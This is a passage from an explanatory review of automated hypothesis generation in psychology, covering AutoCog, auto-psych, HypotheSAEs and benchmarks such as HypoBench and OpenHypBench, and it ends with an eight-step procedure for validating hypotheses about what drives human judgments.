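Suppose the current theories are take-the-best and weighted addition. Each theory has an advocate, a language model prompted to propose an experiment whose results its theory will predict better than the rival will. The advocate picks the number of experts, their reliabilities, the rating scale and the pairs of products. It also writes a metric, which turns the choices into one number. If expert 1 favours product A and experts 2 and 3 favour product B, the metric could be the share of people who choose A. Take-the-best predicts a high share and weighted addition a low one.

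Before recruiting anyone, AutoCog simulates the experiment under both theories. It accepts the design if the metric would differ significantly between the theories (p < 0.01) with 25 participants. An advocate can try three experiments with four metrics each, and if none passes, AutoCog runs the last one anyway.

AutoCog then recruits 25 new people for each advocate's experiment, and each person earns 80 cents for making about 96 choices. To score the theories, AutoCog simulates both on every experiment so far and compares the simulated metrics with the real ones. A theory has to predict how a whole group will behave, because AutoCog does not fit the programs to individual participants.

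Another language model, acting as arbiter, reads the results, diagnoses what went wrong and picks the theory to change. It can keep that theory's description and request a new program, or replace both. A model then generates up to ten candidates, and AutoCog keeps the one whose simulated metrics are closest to the observed ones. In the next cycle, AutoCog tests this theory against the surviving one in new experiments with new people.

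The language model sees all the earlier results when it writes candidate theories, so a good score on those results is partly due to fitting. Each new experiment is a fair test when it is run, but its results are then used to write later theories. A theory's final average score over all the experiments is therefore not a test on held-out data.

### Recovering planted strategies

Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated participants who followed a known strategy. That strategy was never one of the two theories AutoCog started with. AutoCog recovered take-the-best, tallying and weighted addition, even when coin flips replaced half or three quarters of the choices. With three quarters replaced, a participant whose strategy favours A picks A only 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5).

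A language model judged how closely each recovered theory matched the planted mechanism, from 0 to 1. In the published examples for take-the-best, the score was 1.00 with no noise, 1.00 with half the choices replaced and 0.83 with three quarters replaced. When every choice was a coin flip, AutoCog produced a theory of near-random guessing. This is reassuring, because a system that could produce a plausible story for any data would have found a strategy in the coin flips too.

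However, all three strategies are in textbooks, so a language model might propose them regardless of the data. The team therefore planted six others that a model would be unlikely to propose on its own.

| Strategy | What the simulated participant does |
|---|---|
| Take-the-worst | Consults the experts from least to most reliable and stops at the first who rates the products differently |
| Single-cue | Follows the least reliable expert and guesses if that expert rates the products equally |
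| Anti-majority | Picks the product that most of the three textbook strategies would reject |
| Perseveration | Repeats the previous response |
| Alternation | Switches response every time |
| Random | Guesses |

AutoCog recovered most of these within five cycles. The single-cue and anti-majority strategies took up to 20 cycles, and the theories recovered for them matched the behaviour but not always the mechanism.

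The anti-majority strategy shows how that can happen. With four experts who are 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable, the majority of the three textbook strategies always picks the same product as weighted addition, unless the weighted totals are tied. A program that chose against weighted addition would therefore make almost the same choices as the anti-majority strategy, without using the other two textbook strategies. The team scored recovery on pairs with these reliabilities, so a perfect score could not show which of the two programs was right.

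AutoCog recovered the unusual strategies, which answers one of Wang's worries, that a system might only repeat textbook psychology. But each simulated participant followed a single rule that fits in a few lines of code. Real people may not follow such a rule, and AutoCog could still return a tidy program if they don't.

### Targeted or random experiments

Jagadish and colleagues also tested whether the advocates' experiments were necessary, by replacing them with random ones. They planted three strategies and ran AutoCog three times for each.

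| Planted strategy | Recovered with advocates' experiments | Recovered with random experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Take-the-worst | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Perseveration | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The targeted experiments seem to help with unusual strategies, though the evidence comes from only three runs. It is also unclear why the choice of products should matter so much for a participant who ignores them and repeats the last response.

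Even AutoCog's successes with perseveration varied, since only two of the three runs produced a program that read the participant's earlier choices. A program in which each person always presses a favourite key would behave almost identically, but it describes a different habit.

Other simulations favour random experiments. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) modelled groups of scientists who choose experiments and build theories from the results. Simulated scientists who used their theories to choose experiments collected a narrower set of data, so they were less likely to find observations that contradicted those theories. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova calls the result an "illusion of progress", but says it is too early for human scientists to abandon carefully designed experiments.

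These findings are compatible because finding a simple planted rule is a different task from describing choices in a wide range of situations. AutoCog's experiments mostly use pairs for which the two theories current at the time made different predictions. A theory that predicts choices between these pairs better than its rivals may still do badly on other pairs.

### Ten experiments with people

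In the first run with people, experts gave each product a rating of 0 or 1, and AutoCog began with take-the-best and weighted addition. Five cycles produced ten experiments with 250 participants. The winning theory appeared in the second cycle and survived every later one. It gives expert *i*, whose reliability is *rᵢ*, the weight

$$w_i=r_i^{\gamma},$$

where *γ* differs between people. If *γ* is 0, every expert counts equally, which is tallying. If *γ* is 1, this is weighted addition, and if it is very large, the most reliable expert dominates, as in take-the-best. Suppose an expert who is 90% reliable favours A and experts who are 80% and 70% reliable favour B. With a *γ* of 3, B wins by 0.86 to 0.73, but with a *γ* of 5, A wins by 0.59 to 0.50.

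GeCCo's discount theory is similar to AutoCog's, but it cannot reduce to tallying. Researchers who used scientific regret minimisation had also arrived at a theory much like AutoCog's, and *Automated scientific minimization of regret for cognitive modeling* applies an automated version of that method to the same kind of task. Jagadish and colleagues note that these models became public after the training cutoff of AutoCog's language model, so the language model probably did not copy them.

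The better test used people's choices from 24 pairs of products, which Hilbig and Moshagen had published in 2014 and AutoCog had not used in its search. For each pair, the team compared the share of people who chose product B with the share each theory predicted, then averaged the squared errors across the pairs.

| Theory | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| AutoCog's theory | 0.038 |
| Weighted addition | 0.054 |
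| Take-the-best | 0.076 |
| Tallying | 0.078 |

AutoCog's theory outperformed the alternatives on people and products that had not shaped it, which is good evidence that it captured more than the quirks of its own experiments. But its advantage over weighted addition was modest. After taking square roots, its typical error was about 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for weighted addition. The theory's typical error in AutoCog's own ten experiments was about 10 points.

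Some of this error may come from the assumed mix of people rather than the rule. The program lets *γ* range from 0 to 10. If simulated participants are spread evenly over that range, about 60% have a *γ* above 4 and side with the most reliable expert in the example above. Real people may be distributed quite differently, so the score depends on both the rule and the assumed distribution.

### Two theories that fitted equally well

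In the second run, experts could give ratings on a longer scale, such as 0 to 5. AutoCog began with take-the-best and tallying, and had replaced both after another ten experiments. The two final theories had an average squared error of 0.018, compared with 0.128 for take-the-best and 0.148 for tallying. The starting theories were easy to improve on because neither uses the size of the difference between two ratings.

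In one of the final theories, returns diminish, so each extra point matters less as ratings rise. In the other, people treat a rating as satisfactory only if it reaches a threshold, then add up the reliabilities of the experts who gave satisfactory ratings. The theories' errors were the same to three decimal places, and their correlations with people's choices (0.77 for diminishing returns and 0.80 for the threshold) did not differ significantly.

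Jagadish and colleagues chose the diminishing-returns theory for a follow-up study after plotting the predictions. The threshold theory predicted that between 45% and 55% of people would choose B for 72 of the 134 pairs (54%), while the diminishing-returns theory did so for 27 (20%). A theory is easier to test when its predictions are further from 50%, so this was a sensible way to choose. But it isn't evidence that the diminishing-returns theory is true, since the threshold theory's predictions were no less accurate overall.

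The predictions may be cautious because of the range of thresholds in AutoCog's program, not because of the idea of a threshold itself. The program allows thresholds from 0 to 10. When the rating scale stops at 5, a simulated participant with a threshold of 7 finds every rating unsatisfactory and has to guess. If thresholds are spread evenly over the range, half of the simulated participants guess on every pair, which pulls all the predictions towards 50%. The verbal theory doesn't imply that half of people are impossible to satisfy, and a narrower range might have produced predictions further from 50% from the same idea.

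Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether a program runs and predicts the data, but not whether it faithfully implements the theory described in words. The data can therefore count for or against a program without testing the verbal theory. Anyone who wants to use the description as a hypothesis also has to read the code.

### Three predictions about diminishing returns

The chosen program converts a rating *x* into a value

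$$u(x)=(x+s)^{\alpha}-s^{\alpha},$$

then weights the values by the experts' reliabilities and adds them up. The curve flattens as ratings rise if *α* is below 1, and *s* controls how steep it is near zero.

If product A has ratings [1,4,2,2] and product B has ratings [0,5,2,2], A is one point ahead with the first expert and B is one point ahead with the second. When *α* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, the step from 0 to 1 is worth 0.41 and the step from 4 to 5 is worth 0.21. If the two experts are equally reliable, diminishing returns therefore give A the higher score, while ordinary weighted addition scores the products equally.

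The team preregistered three predictions and tested them on 150 new people. The first was that when diminishing returns and an older theory predict different choices, people would choose the product predicted by diminishing returns. The second was that people would prefer a one-point advantage low on the scale to one high on the scale, as in the example. The third was that raising all the ratings by the same amount would weaken people's preferences. For instance, the preference between [2,0,1,1] and [0,2,1,1] should be stronger than the one between [5,3,4,4] and [3,5,4,4].

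| Prediction | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with diminishing returns over weighted addition | 50 | 63.2% of choices |
| Sides with diminishing returns over tallying | 50 (the same) | 67.8% |
| Sides with diminishing returns over take-the-best | 50 (the same) | 63.4% |
| Prefers the advantage low on the scale | 100 | 58.2% |
| Preference weakens when all ratings rise | 100 (the same) | from 77.4% to 74.5% |

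The results for the first two predictions are clear. All three comparisons with older theories remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the 58.2% figure has a 95% interval of 54.3% to 62.1%. The comparison with weighted addition matters most, because that theory does use the size of the ratings.

For the second prediction, 50% is the right benchmark only if the low advantage comes from the more reliable expert as often as from the less reliable one. Otherwise, weighted addition could also predict a figure above 50%. The third prediction avoids this problem because it compares each pair with a raised version of itself, but it has the weakest support. The drop was 2.9 percentage points, with a one-tailed p of 0.036. A one-tailed test is legitimate because the team preregistered the direction, but the 95% interval includes zero (−0.3 to 6.1 points).

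The drop is also smaller than the theory predicts with *α* at 0.5 and *s* at 1. On that curve, a gap between 3 and 5 is worth 39% less than a gap between 0 and 2. Ignoring lapses and differences between people, that should have lowered the share from 77.4% to about 68%. If people do have such a curve in this task, it is probably much closer to a straight line.

### A confirmed pattern and an open mechanism

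The follow-up study confirms that, in this task, a difference between low ratings influences people more than an equal difference between high ones. The experimenters set the ratings themselves, so the result does not have the confounding problem that arises with headlines or mugshots. It is much less clear that people produce this pattern by passing each rating through a smooth curve.

The team compared diminishing returns with the three older theories, but not with the threshold theory that had tied with it. Someone who counts any rating of 1 or more as satisfactory would choose [1,4,2,2] over [0,5,2,2], because only the second product has an unsatisfactory rating. They would also prefer one of [2,0,1,1] and [0,2,1,1] if the first two experts differed in reliability, but would be indifferent between the raised versions, where every rating is satisfactory. If one person in six chose like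 this and everyone else was indifferent between the products in pairs like the first, about 58% of choices would favour the low advantage, as the team found.

Average choices don't separate these theories well, because averaging over many people with different thresholds, most of them low, would also produce a smooth curve. Each person's choices would be more informative. Someone with a threshold should respond to only one step on the scale, while someone with diminishing returns should respond to every step, but a little less each time.

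Perception could also explain this result. Participants saw each rating as a number and a partly filled bar, and a one-point difference may be more noticeable between short bars than between long ones. Showing only the numbers would test this. Different mechanisms can predict similar results, even for interventions, so Murphy avoids choosing between them and scores models only on how well they predict new experiments.

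Jagadish and colleagues call the regularity "a new and confirmed fact about how people decide" and note that it echoes prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. In that theory, people become less sensitive to changes further from a reference point, so the difference between gaining 10 and 20 dollars feels larger than the difference between 110 and 120. The new finding is that the same pattern appears in how people use expert ratings. AutoCog's language model was surely trained on text about prospect theory, so this was probably an old idea applied to a new task. That doesn't weaken the preregistered test, but it makes the case weak evidence that AutoCog can find a principle that psychologists have never thought of.

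The products were fictitious and participants saw exactly how reliable each expert was, so the result does not show that shoppers discount the difference between four and five stars. AutoCog could vary the experts, the scale and the ratings, but not the bars or the wording of the instructions, so it could not have discovered any influence they had.

### A similar system with larger theories

Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, describe auto-psych, which also writes theories as programs and tests them on people recruited online. Where AutoCog has two advocates, auto-psych keeps a pool of models and picks the questions with the highest expected information gain,

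$$H(M)-E\big[H(M\mid\text{response})\big].$$

*H* measures uncertainty about which model is right. If two models are equally likely, that uncertainty is one bit. If one predicts that 80% of people will choose A and the other predicts 20%, a single response reduces the uncertainty by 0.28 bits on average. If both predict 80%, a response does not reduce the uncertainty.

One of the tasks was a reference game, in which people see several pictures and one word and guess which picture the speaker means. Three runs each produced a new model, and Prystawski and colleagues compared these with the best starting model in a preregistered study of 1,108 new people. They chose half of the displays to distinguish between the models and the other half at random. The table shows each new model's advantage in log predictive density, which measures how much probability a model gives to people's choices. An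 asterisk marks each significant overall advantage.

| New model | Displays chosen to separate models | Random displays | All displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +142.2 | +55.7 | +197.9* |
| Run 2 | +26.5 | −18.4 | +8.1 |
| Run 3 | +28.8 | +31.9 | +60.8* |

Two of the three models therefore predicted new people's choices better than the best starting model. The model from run 2 did somewhat better on the targeted displays and somewhat worse on the random ones. Neither difference is significant, but the work of Dubova and colleagues would lead us to expect this pattern, and a study with only targeted displays would not have shown it.

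The best model has 17 adjustable parameters, while none of the starting models has more than seven. Prystawski and colleagues removed its mechanisms one at a time and found that losing the first five made almost no difference to its predictions. These included a preference that depended on whether a picture was in colour or monochrome, although none of the pictures was monochrome. So a model can predict well while containing a claim about people that was never tested. Removing more mechanisms soon made the predictions worse, which means much of the model's complexity helped it predict.

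The preregistered comparison tested whole models, so it does not show which of the best model's claims about people are true. One of these claims is that when a word fits three or four pictures, people favour the object with the fewest or the most features over those in between. Prystawski and colleagues found this pattern by searching the data afterwards, so it still needs its own test, like the ones Jagadish and colleagues ran for diminishing returns.

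## Measuring how often a method produces a false hypothesis

Jagadish and colleagues recruited 150 people to test three predictions from a single theory. A team with dozens of proposals can't afford a study like that for each one, so it would help to know what share of a method's proposals is usually false. Researchers can't measure that share on real judgments, because nobody has a complete list of what drives them. Of the 20 hypotheses about headlines from HypotheSAEs, 15 passed a held-out test, but some of those 15 may name features that correlate with the judgments without driving them, and some of the other five may be true. Researchers can count false hypotheses only in data where they know the drivers, because they either planted them or made sure there weren't any.

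### Five topics hidden in Wikipedia

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on 11,979 Wikipedia articles that people had sorted into narrow topics, such as the television series *The Simpsons*. They took the five most common topics and labelled an article 1 if it belonged to any of them and 0 otherwise. They gave HypotheSAEs and the three competing methods the articles and labels, but not the topics, and had each method produce five hypotheses.

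A correct hypothesis may use different words from the name of the topic, so the team compared the articles that each one picked out. GPT-4o-mini marked 2,000 held-out articles for each hypothesis. A program then matched the five hypotheses to the five topics, one to one, so that the marks correlated as closely as possible with the true topics. For each match, the team calculated

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

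As before, precision is low if a hypothesis is too broad, and recall is low if it is too narrow. The table shows the average F1 on this test and two others, one with 15 hidden Wikipedia topics and one with five hidden topics in 21,149 legislative bills.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
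| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The score of 0.58 understates how well HypotheSAEs did. It recovered two of the five Wikipedia topics exactly and came close on the other three. One of its hypotheses was about highways in New York State, while the true topic covered roads across the American Northeast. If 40% of the topic's articles were about New York, this hypothesis would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. Another hypothesis mentioned historical battles, while the true topic included only battles since 1800.

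The other methods made worse mistakes. BERTopic missed the topic of battles and proposed state highways more than once. Three of NLParam's five hypotheses and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any of the topics.

Hidden topics are probably easier to find than human motives. A text's topic is one of its most obvious properties, and the labels always followed the topics. People are inconsistent and differ from one another. The team also set each method to produce the right number of hypotheses. The five hypotheses from HypotheSAEs predicted the Wikipedia labels with an AUC of 0.84, while its 20 hypotheses about headlines reached only 0.69.

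A method that is good at finding topics may not do as well on other tasks. BERTopic, which groups texts by topic, easily beat NLParam and HypoGeniC on Wikipedia but found fewer significant hypotheses about headlines than either. It did better on restaurant reviews and political speeches, where the subject of a text probably matters more.

### Making the rule harder to find

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varies the difficulty. Most of its 194 datasets are built around invented rules about topics such as college admission and voting. In the simplest admissions dataset, students with an A in maths are admitted and all others are rejected. The researchers can add noise by flipping some outcomes at random, or add distractors, which are irrelevant details such as a student's hobbies. They can also make features interact, for instance by admitting only students with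 both an A in maths and a publication.

A method's discovery rate is the share of true features it finds multiplied by how accurately it describes their effects. A method that finds four of five features and correctly describes the effects of two of those four scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The table shows how HypoGeniC did with two language models.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | GPT-4o-mini |
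|---|---|---|
| One feature, no noise or distractors | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| With added noise | 40.0% | 36.2% |
| With added distractors | 38.3% | 41.7% |

Interactions between two features caused little trouble, and two other models did better with them than with single features. With deeper interactions, the best model's discovery rate was only 38.8%. Liu and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, but they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models would probably do better, though noise and distractors are likely to remain difficult because real judgments have plenty of both.

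Some of the rules, such as good grades helping a student get into college, can be guessed without any data. When given only a description of the task, models scored above 50% on the simplest versions of college admission and shoe sales, but below 20% on voting and personality.

Liu and colleagues therefore reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. Most of the models could still recover simple reversed rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% when the rules were complex. AutoCog was tested on unlikely strategies for the same reason. A method that does well only on plausible rules would be poor at finding an unexpected driver, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

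A more basic limitation of the discovery rate is that it penalises a method for missing true hypotheses but not for adding false ones, so a method could score well by proposing as many hypotheses as possible.

### Counting the false proposals

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark that counts false hypotheses. It consists of 15 large tables of simulated data on subjects such as shopping, health and education, with 351 planted causes in total. The column names and typical values come from real datasets, but a hidden simulation determines the outcomes. Some columns are decoys, which correlate with a true cause but have no effect on the outcome.

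A method is given only the table and the name of the outcome. To check a proposed hypothesis, the evaluator changes the named variable in the simulation, recalculates everything that depends on it, and measures how much the outcome changes. Changing a decoy does not change the outcome, just as making a chatbot's answer sound more confident would not change the judgments of readers who cared only about length.

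The table gives the results for six of the nine methods. All the methods that use a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Proposals that were true | Planted causes found |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent (the paper's own method) | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 31% | 39% |
| AutoDiscovery, an agent that looks for surprising results | 21% | 38% |
| Predictive model, with a language model interpreting it | 20% | 40% |
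| Language model that cannot run code | 18% | 33% |
| Search for correlations | 0% | 1% |

More than half of the best method's proposals were therefore false. For a language model that could not run code to test its ideas, about four out of five proposals were false.

These figures partly reflect a strict standard. A proposal has to give the right direction and conditions, and the
size of the effect to within 10%. If customers who haven't bought anything for 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave, a proposal that puts the effect at seven points counts as false, even though it names a real driver and its direction. The share of proposals that name something with no effect must therefore be lower than the table suggests, but the totals don't show how much lower.

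HypAgent's advantage came mainly from checking each idea before accepting it. It looks for subgroups in which the effect differs and for confounders that might explain the effect away. When the researchers removed this step, the share of true proposals fell from 47% to 16%. More data was a poor substitute for these checks, since going from ten thousand rows to ten million improved HypAgent's overall score but left most of the other methods the same or worse. We should expect this if many of the errors come from confounding, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

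The rate for text could be higher, because a method applied to chatbot answers has to identify the features, describe them and have an annotator mark them, while the variables in a table are already named and measured. The planted causes may also have been unusually easy to guess, because another Claude model proposed them.

Sengupta and colleagues report a much lower estimate for text. Data scientists who reviewed the output of their ExperiGen system judged fewer than 5% of its discoveries to be false, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. But those hypotheses were about real data, and the reviewers did not know the true causes. They could notice a faulty analysis or an obvious confounder, but not a confounder that nobody had thought of, so the 5% is better understood as the rate of mistakes that a careful reader can spot.

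### Shuffling the judgments

Researchers can also test a method without a simulation by taking real texts and reassigning the judgments among them at random. For pairs of headlines, they can toss a coin to decide which one "won". Nothing in the texts can then explain the judgments, so when they rerun the whole method from the beginning, every hypothesis it reports as significant is false. Repeating both steps, perhaps 100 times, gives the average number of false hypotheses that the method produces by chance.

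For HypotheSAEs on headlines, with 20 hypotheses and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.25%, that average should be 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 false successes per run, or one in every 20 runs. If shuffled runs produced about that many, luck could not account for the 15 successes on the real data. An average of three per run would mean that something was wrong with the procedure. Perhaps the researchers had chosen between wordings using the test data, or the annotator could see which headline won.

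Researchers have to shuffle the judgments before the method's first step, because shuffling only the held-out judgments after choosing hypotheses could miss mistakes made while choosing. They also need to preserve any repetition in the data. For example, Upworthy reused some headlines, and if copies of a headline receive unrelated outcomes after shuffling, the test may miss errors caused by the repetition.

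Reading the hypotheses from the shuffled runs, as well as counting them, can help show whether a model's hypotheses come from the judgments. A language model given randomly chosen winners may still propose that readers like surprise, because that claim appears in its training data. If it proposes much the same list for real and shuffled judgments, the list probably came from its training rather than from the judgments, though the hypotheses could still be true.

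In an equivalent test, Jagadish and colleagues gave AutoCog simulated participants who chose entirely at random, and it correctly returned a theory of near-random guessing.

Shuffling can't reveal confounding. In the invented data on chatbots, the confident answer won 60% of the pairs because it was usually longer. If we replaced the winners with coin flips, it would win about 50%, because shuffling breaks the link between length and winning too. The false hypothesis about confidence would then fail on the shuffled judgments but still pass on the original ones. A method could therefore find almost nothing in shuffled judgments and still be wrong about most of what it finds in real ones. Testing for this kind of error requires planted decoys like those in OpenHypBench.

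### Good descriptions of a random network

A related test randomises the network instead of the judgments. Methods like HypotheSAEs use fidelity scores to check their descriptions of features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such scores drop when the network has learned nothing.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They used another language model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder. They then scored each description by testing whether a model could use it to identify if the marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

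The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest network, while the smallest network showed a clearer gap. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect features with no consistent meaning, but it often doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

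The likely reason is that a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. Some of its features will be active for a single word, and a description such as "the word 'school'" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

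The descriptions can still be true. A feature can detect the word "school", and mentioning a school might attract clicks. The result doesn't apply directly to HypotheSAEs, which starts from a trained model's representations of whole texts, but it shows that high fidelity is weak evidence of having found anything deeper than vocabulary. Regardless of this result, fidelity is not evidence that a feature influences a judgment.

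Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks. For hypothesis generation, this could mean replacing the text representations with ones from a random network and rerunning the method. If the resulting hypotheses predicted held-out judgments just as well, simple differences in wording would be enough to explain the original success.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses another baseline, which shuffles the descriptions among the features. A precise description should score much worse when paired with the wrong feature, while a vague one that fits almost any text, such as "expresses an opinion", would score only slightly worse.

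### Asking experts what sounds plausible

Planted drivers and shuffled data take effort to set up, and many researchers have instead asked experts to rate the hypotheses. In an early example, *Machine-Assisted Social Psychology Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Banker, Chatterjee and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on more than 100,000 social psychology abstracts. Experts rated its hypotheses about as highly as human ones for clarity, originality and impact. The team then used GPT-4 without extra training, and experts rated its hypotheses above the human ones on those three qualities and on plausibility and relevance.

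The experts did not know which hypotheses came from a model, so the comparison was a fair measure of how good the hypotheses sounded. But Banker and colleagues did not test whether any of the model's hypotheses were true. By 2024, a language model could write hypotheses that psychologists found more convincing than their colleagues' hypotheses, so an expert's opinion of a hypothesis is a very poor guide to whether it came from good evidence.

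Newer models do at least as well on such ratings. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models background facts from 988 cases, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses. A language model judge compared these hypotheses with one another and with those in experts' finished reports. Three models ranked above the experts overall, and eight did in social science. The judge scored qualities such as insight, grounding in the facts and usefulness, but not whether a hypothesis was correct. The experts had written their reports after investigating, so the judge often ranked a model's untested hypothesis above one that had survived an investigation.

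Sengupta and colleagues used both expert ratings and a real experiment, but on different hypotheses. Professors reviewed 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion in online arguments, and rated 88% of them at least moderately novel and 70% worth pursuing. The experiment tested a hypothesis about sign-up forms, so its success does not show whether the professors had picked out the true claims about persuasion.

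HypoBench allows a more direct comparison, though with predictions rather than experiments. For its seven real tasks, which include headlines and persuasive arguments, GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each method's hypotheses from 1 to 5. HypoBench also measured how accurately a model could use the hypotheses to predict outcomes in data from a different source or subject area. These are the results for hypotheses written by Qwen, one of the four models.

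| How Qwen wrote the hypotheses | Plausibility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the task description alone | 4.21 | 63.4% |
| From published research alone | 4.20 | 62.5% |
| From examples, in one step | 3.77 | 74.5% |
| From examples, revising after errors | 3.49 | 70.5% |
| From examples, with HypoGeniC | 3.94 | 77.8% |
| From examples and published research | 4.14 | 78.0% |

The two sets of hypotheses rated most plausible were the least accurate. Qwen was right 60.1% of the time with no hypotheses, and those sets added only two or three percentage points. The most accurate set was rated nearly as plausible, so the ratings didn't separate the useful hypotheses from the rest. This may be partly because GPT-4o was told to judge plausibility by consistency with existing evidence, which favours hypotheses that repeat what people already believe.

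A plausible explanation can also make its reader more confident without making them more accurate. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a program's forecasts of household energy use, written in a way that had earned high quality ratings in earlier work. In one task, language models acting as judges estimated how large a forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the supporting figures and 39.2% when they also read an explanation, a difference that was not significant. Across five tasks, explanations never improved accuracy, but they raised confidence. A control with placebo text indicated that the mere presence of an explanation was enough to raise it. People may react differently, but the results are a warning against using a model's confidence to choose between hypotheses.

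### Choosing the better hypothesis

Models might still identify true hypotheses if researchers asked about truth instead of quality. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is a preregistered study of this kind of selection. Its hypotheses concern the design of machine-learning systems, such as which change to a neural network helps most when another part has a certain setting. Researchers can check such claims against recorded results. In one condition, they gave the language model the outcomes of 100 real experiments before it proposed ten hypotheses. In separate prompts, they asked models for the probability that each claim was true.

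Selecting among the hypotheses raised the share that were true above what the panel of models predicted. This suggests that selection can do more than pick out claims that models already rate as likely. The result is encouraging for fields where checking a claim takes almost no effort, but most claims about human judgment can't be checked against a table of recorded answers.

The OpenHypBench results are less encouraging. HypAgent and Claude Code could both analyse the data before deciding which hypotheses to submit, but most of their submissions were still false. Researchers could test how well models choose between hypotheses about people by asking them how likely each hypothesis is to be true before an experiment, such as a headline test, and comparing those probabilities with the results. If hypotheses given an 80% chance proved true about 80% of the time, the probabilities would be a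 sound basis for deciding which hypotheses to test next.

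## What the cases share, and a validation procedure drawn from them

The table compares five of the attempts to find drivers of human judgment. The last row covers AutoCog's theory of diminishing returns.

| Case | Who named the feature | Who annotated it | What was held out | Who was blind | Feature changed? | New people tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | People shown generated faces | Other people online | 19,009 arrests, until a journal accepted the article | Raters, to the judges' decisions | Only in generated faces | Laypeople, not judges |
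| Headlines (HypotheSAEs) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | About 4,400 pairs | Both models, to the clicks | No | No |
| Chatbot answers (WIMHF) | A language model | A second language model | 300 pairs per description | Both models, to the votes | No | No |
| Gambles | The model that predicted the choices | GPT-4.1, which summarised the reasons | 1,462 choice problems | The predicting model, to the test choices | No | Only to rate the reasons |
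| Product ratings (AutoCog) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nobody, since the ratings were numbers | The whole follow-up study | Participants, to the hypotheses | Yes | Yes, 150 |

No study in the table both discovered a feature in data and tested it by changing only that feature in real decisions. The mugshot and headline studies used real decisions, but nobody showed those judges or readers versions that differed only in the named feature. AutoCog changed the feature and tested new people, but only with fictitious products. The jargon experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to combining real decisions with a controlled change, though they started from a list of features instead of discovering them in the data.

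"Held out" also means something different in almost every row. Zhu and colleagues split their data by choice problem and kept repeated measurements of the same problem together, so their test covers new gambles but not a new group of people. The mugshot study tested on new defendants, but from the same county.

Which data the proposer may see depends on how its hypotheses will be tested. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) gave their language model the results of every earlier experiment. This did not compromise the follow-up study, because the team registered its predictions before the 150 participants made their choices.

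### Eight steps

As an example, the steps below test the hypothesis that people prefer chatbot answers that sound confident. Each step rules out one way the hypothesis could look true while being false, but leaves another possible.

1. State the claim. Name the feature, the direction, the people and the setting, and say what result would count against it. "Confidence matters" would survive almost any result, because it fits a liking for confident answers and a dislike of them equally well. A precise claim that fits the data by luck gets past this step.

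2. Split the data into three parts, for proposing hypotheses, selecting among them and testing them. Copies of the same item belong in the same part. This exposes a pattern that exists only in the answers the model happened to read. If confident answers are usually longer in all three parts, an effect of length will still look like an effect of confidence.

3. Freeze the wording, along with the annotators' instructions, the rules for excluding data and the analysis. Otherwise "confident" may become "confident and clear" once the researcher sees which version does better. Freezing doesn't help if the description was wrong from the start, for instance because the network had really detected short sentences.

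4. Annotate blind. This stops annotators from seeing confidence in the winners, but they may still mistake every long answer for a confident one.

5. Compare with known features, such as length, topic and position on the screen. If confidence adds nothing among answers of similar length, the hypothesis fails. If confident answers win because they are more accurate, and nobody measured accuracy, it passes.

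6. Change the feature, by showing people counterfactual pairs. Accuracy can't explain the result if both versions make the same claims, even if nobody thought to measure it. A side effect of the editing, such as better grammar in the confident version, still can.

7. Test new people from the population that the claim is about. This rules out a taste peculiar to the first group of raters. Two mechanisms that predict the same choices can both survive, as the threshold and diminishing-returns theories did for product ratings.

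8. Report failures, with the number of hypotheses proposed, selected and tested. Readers can then tell one success in 40 attempts from a success at the first attempt. They still can't see the ideas that someone tried and dropped without keeping a record.

One experiment can cover steps 6 and 7. A hypothesis that has passed only the first five steps identifies a well-tested correlate of human judgments, and it has to pass step 6 before that correlate can be called a driver.

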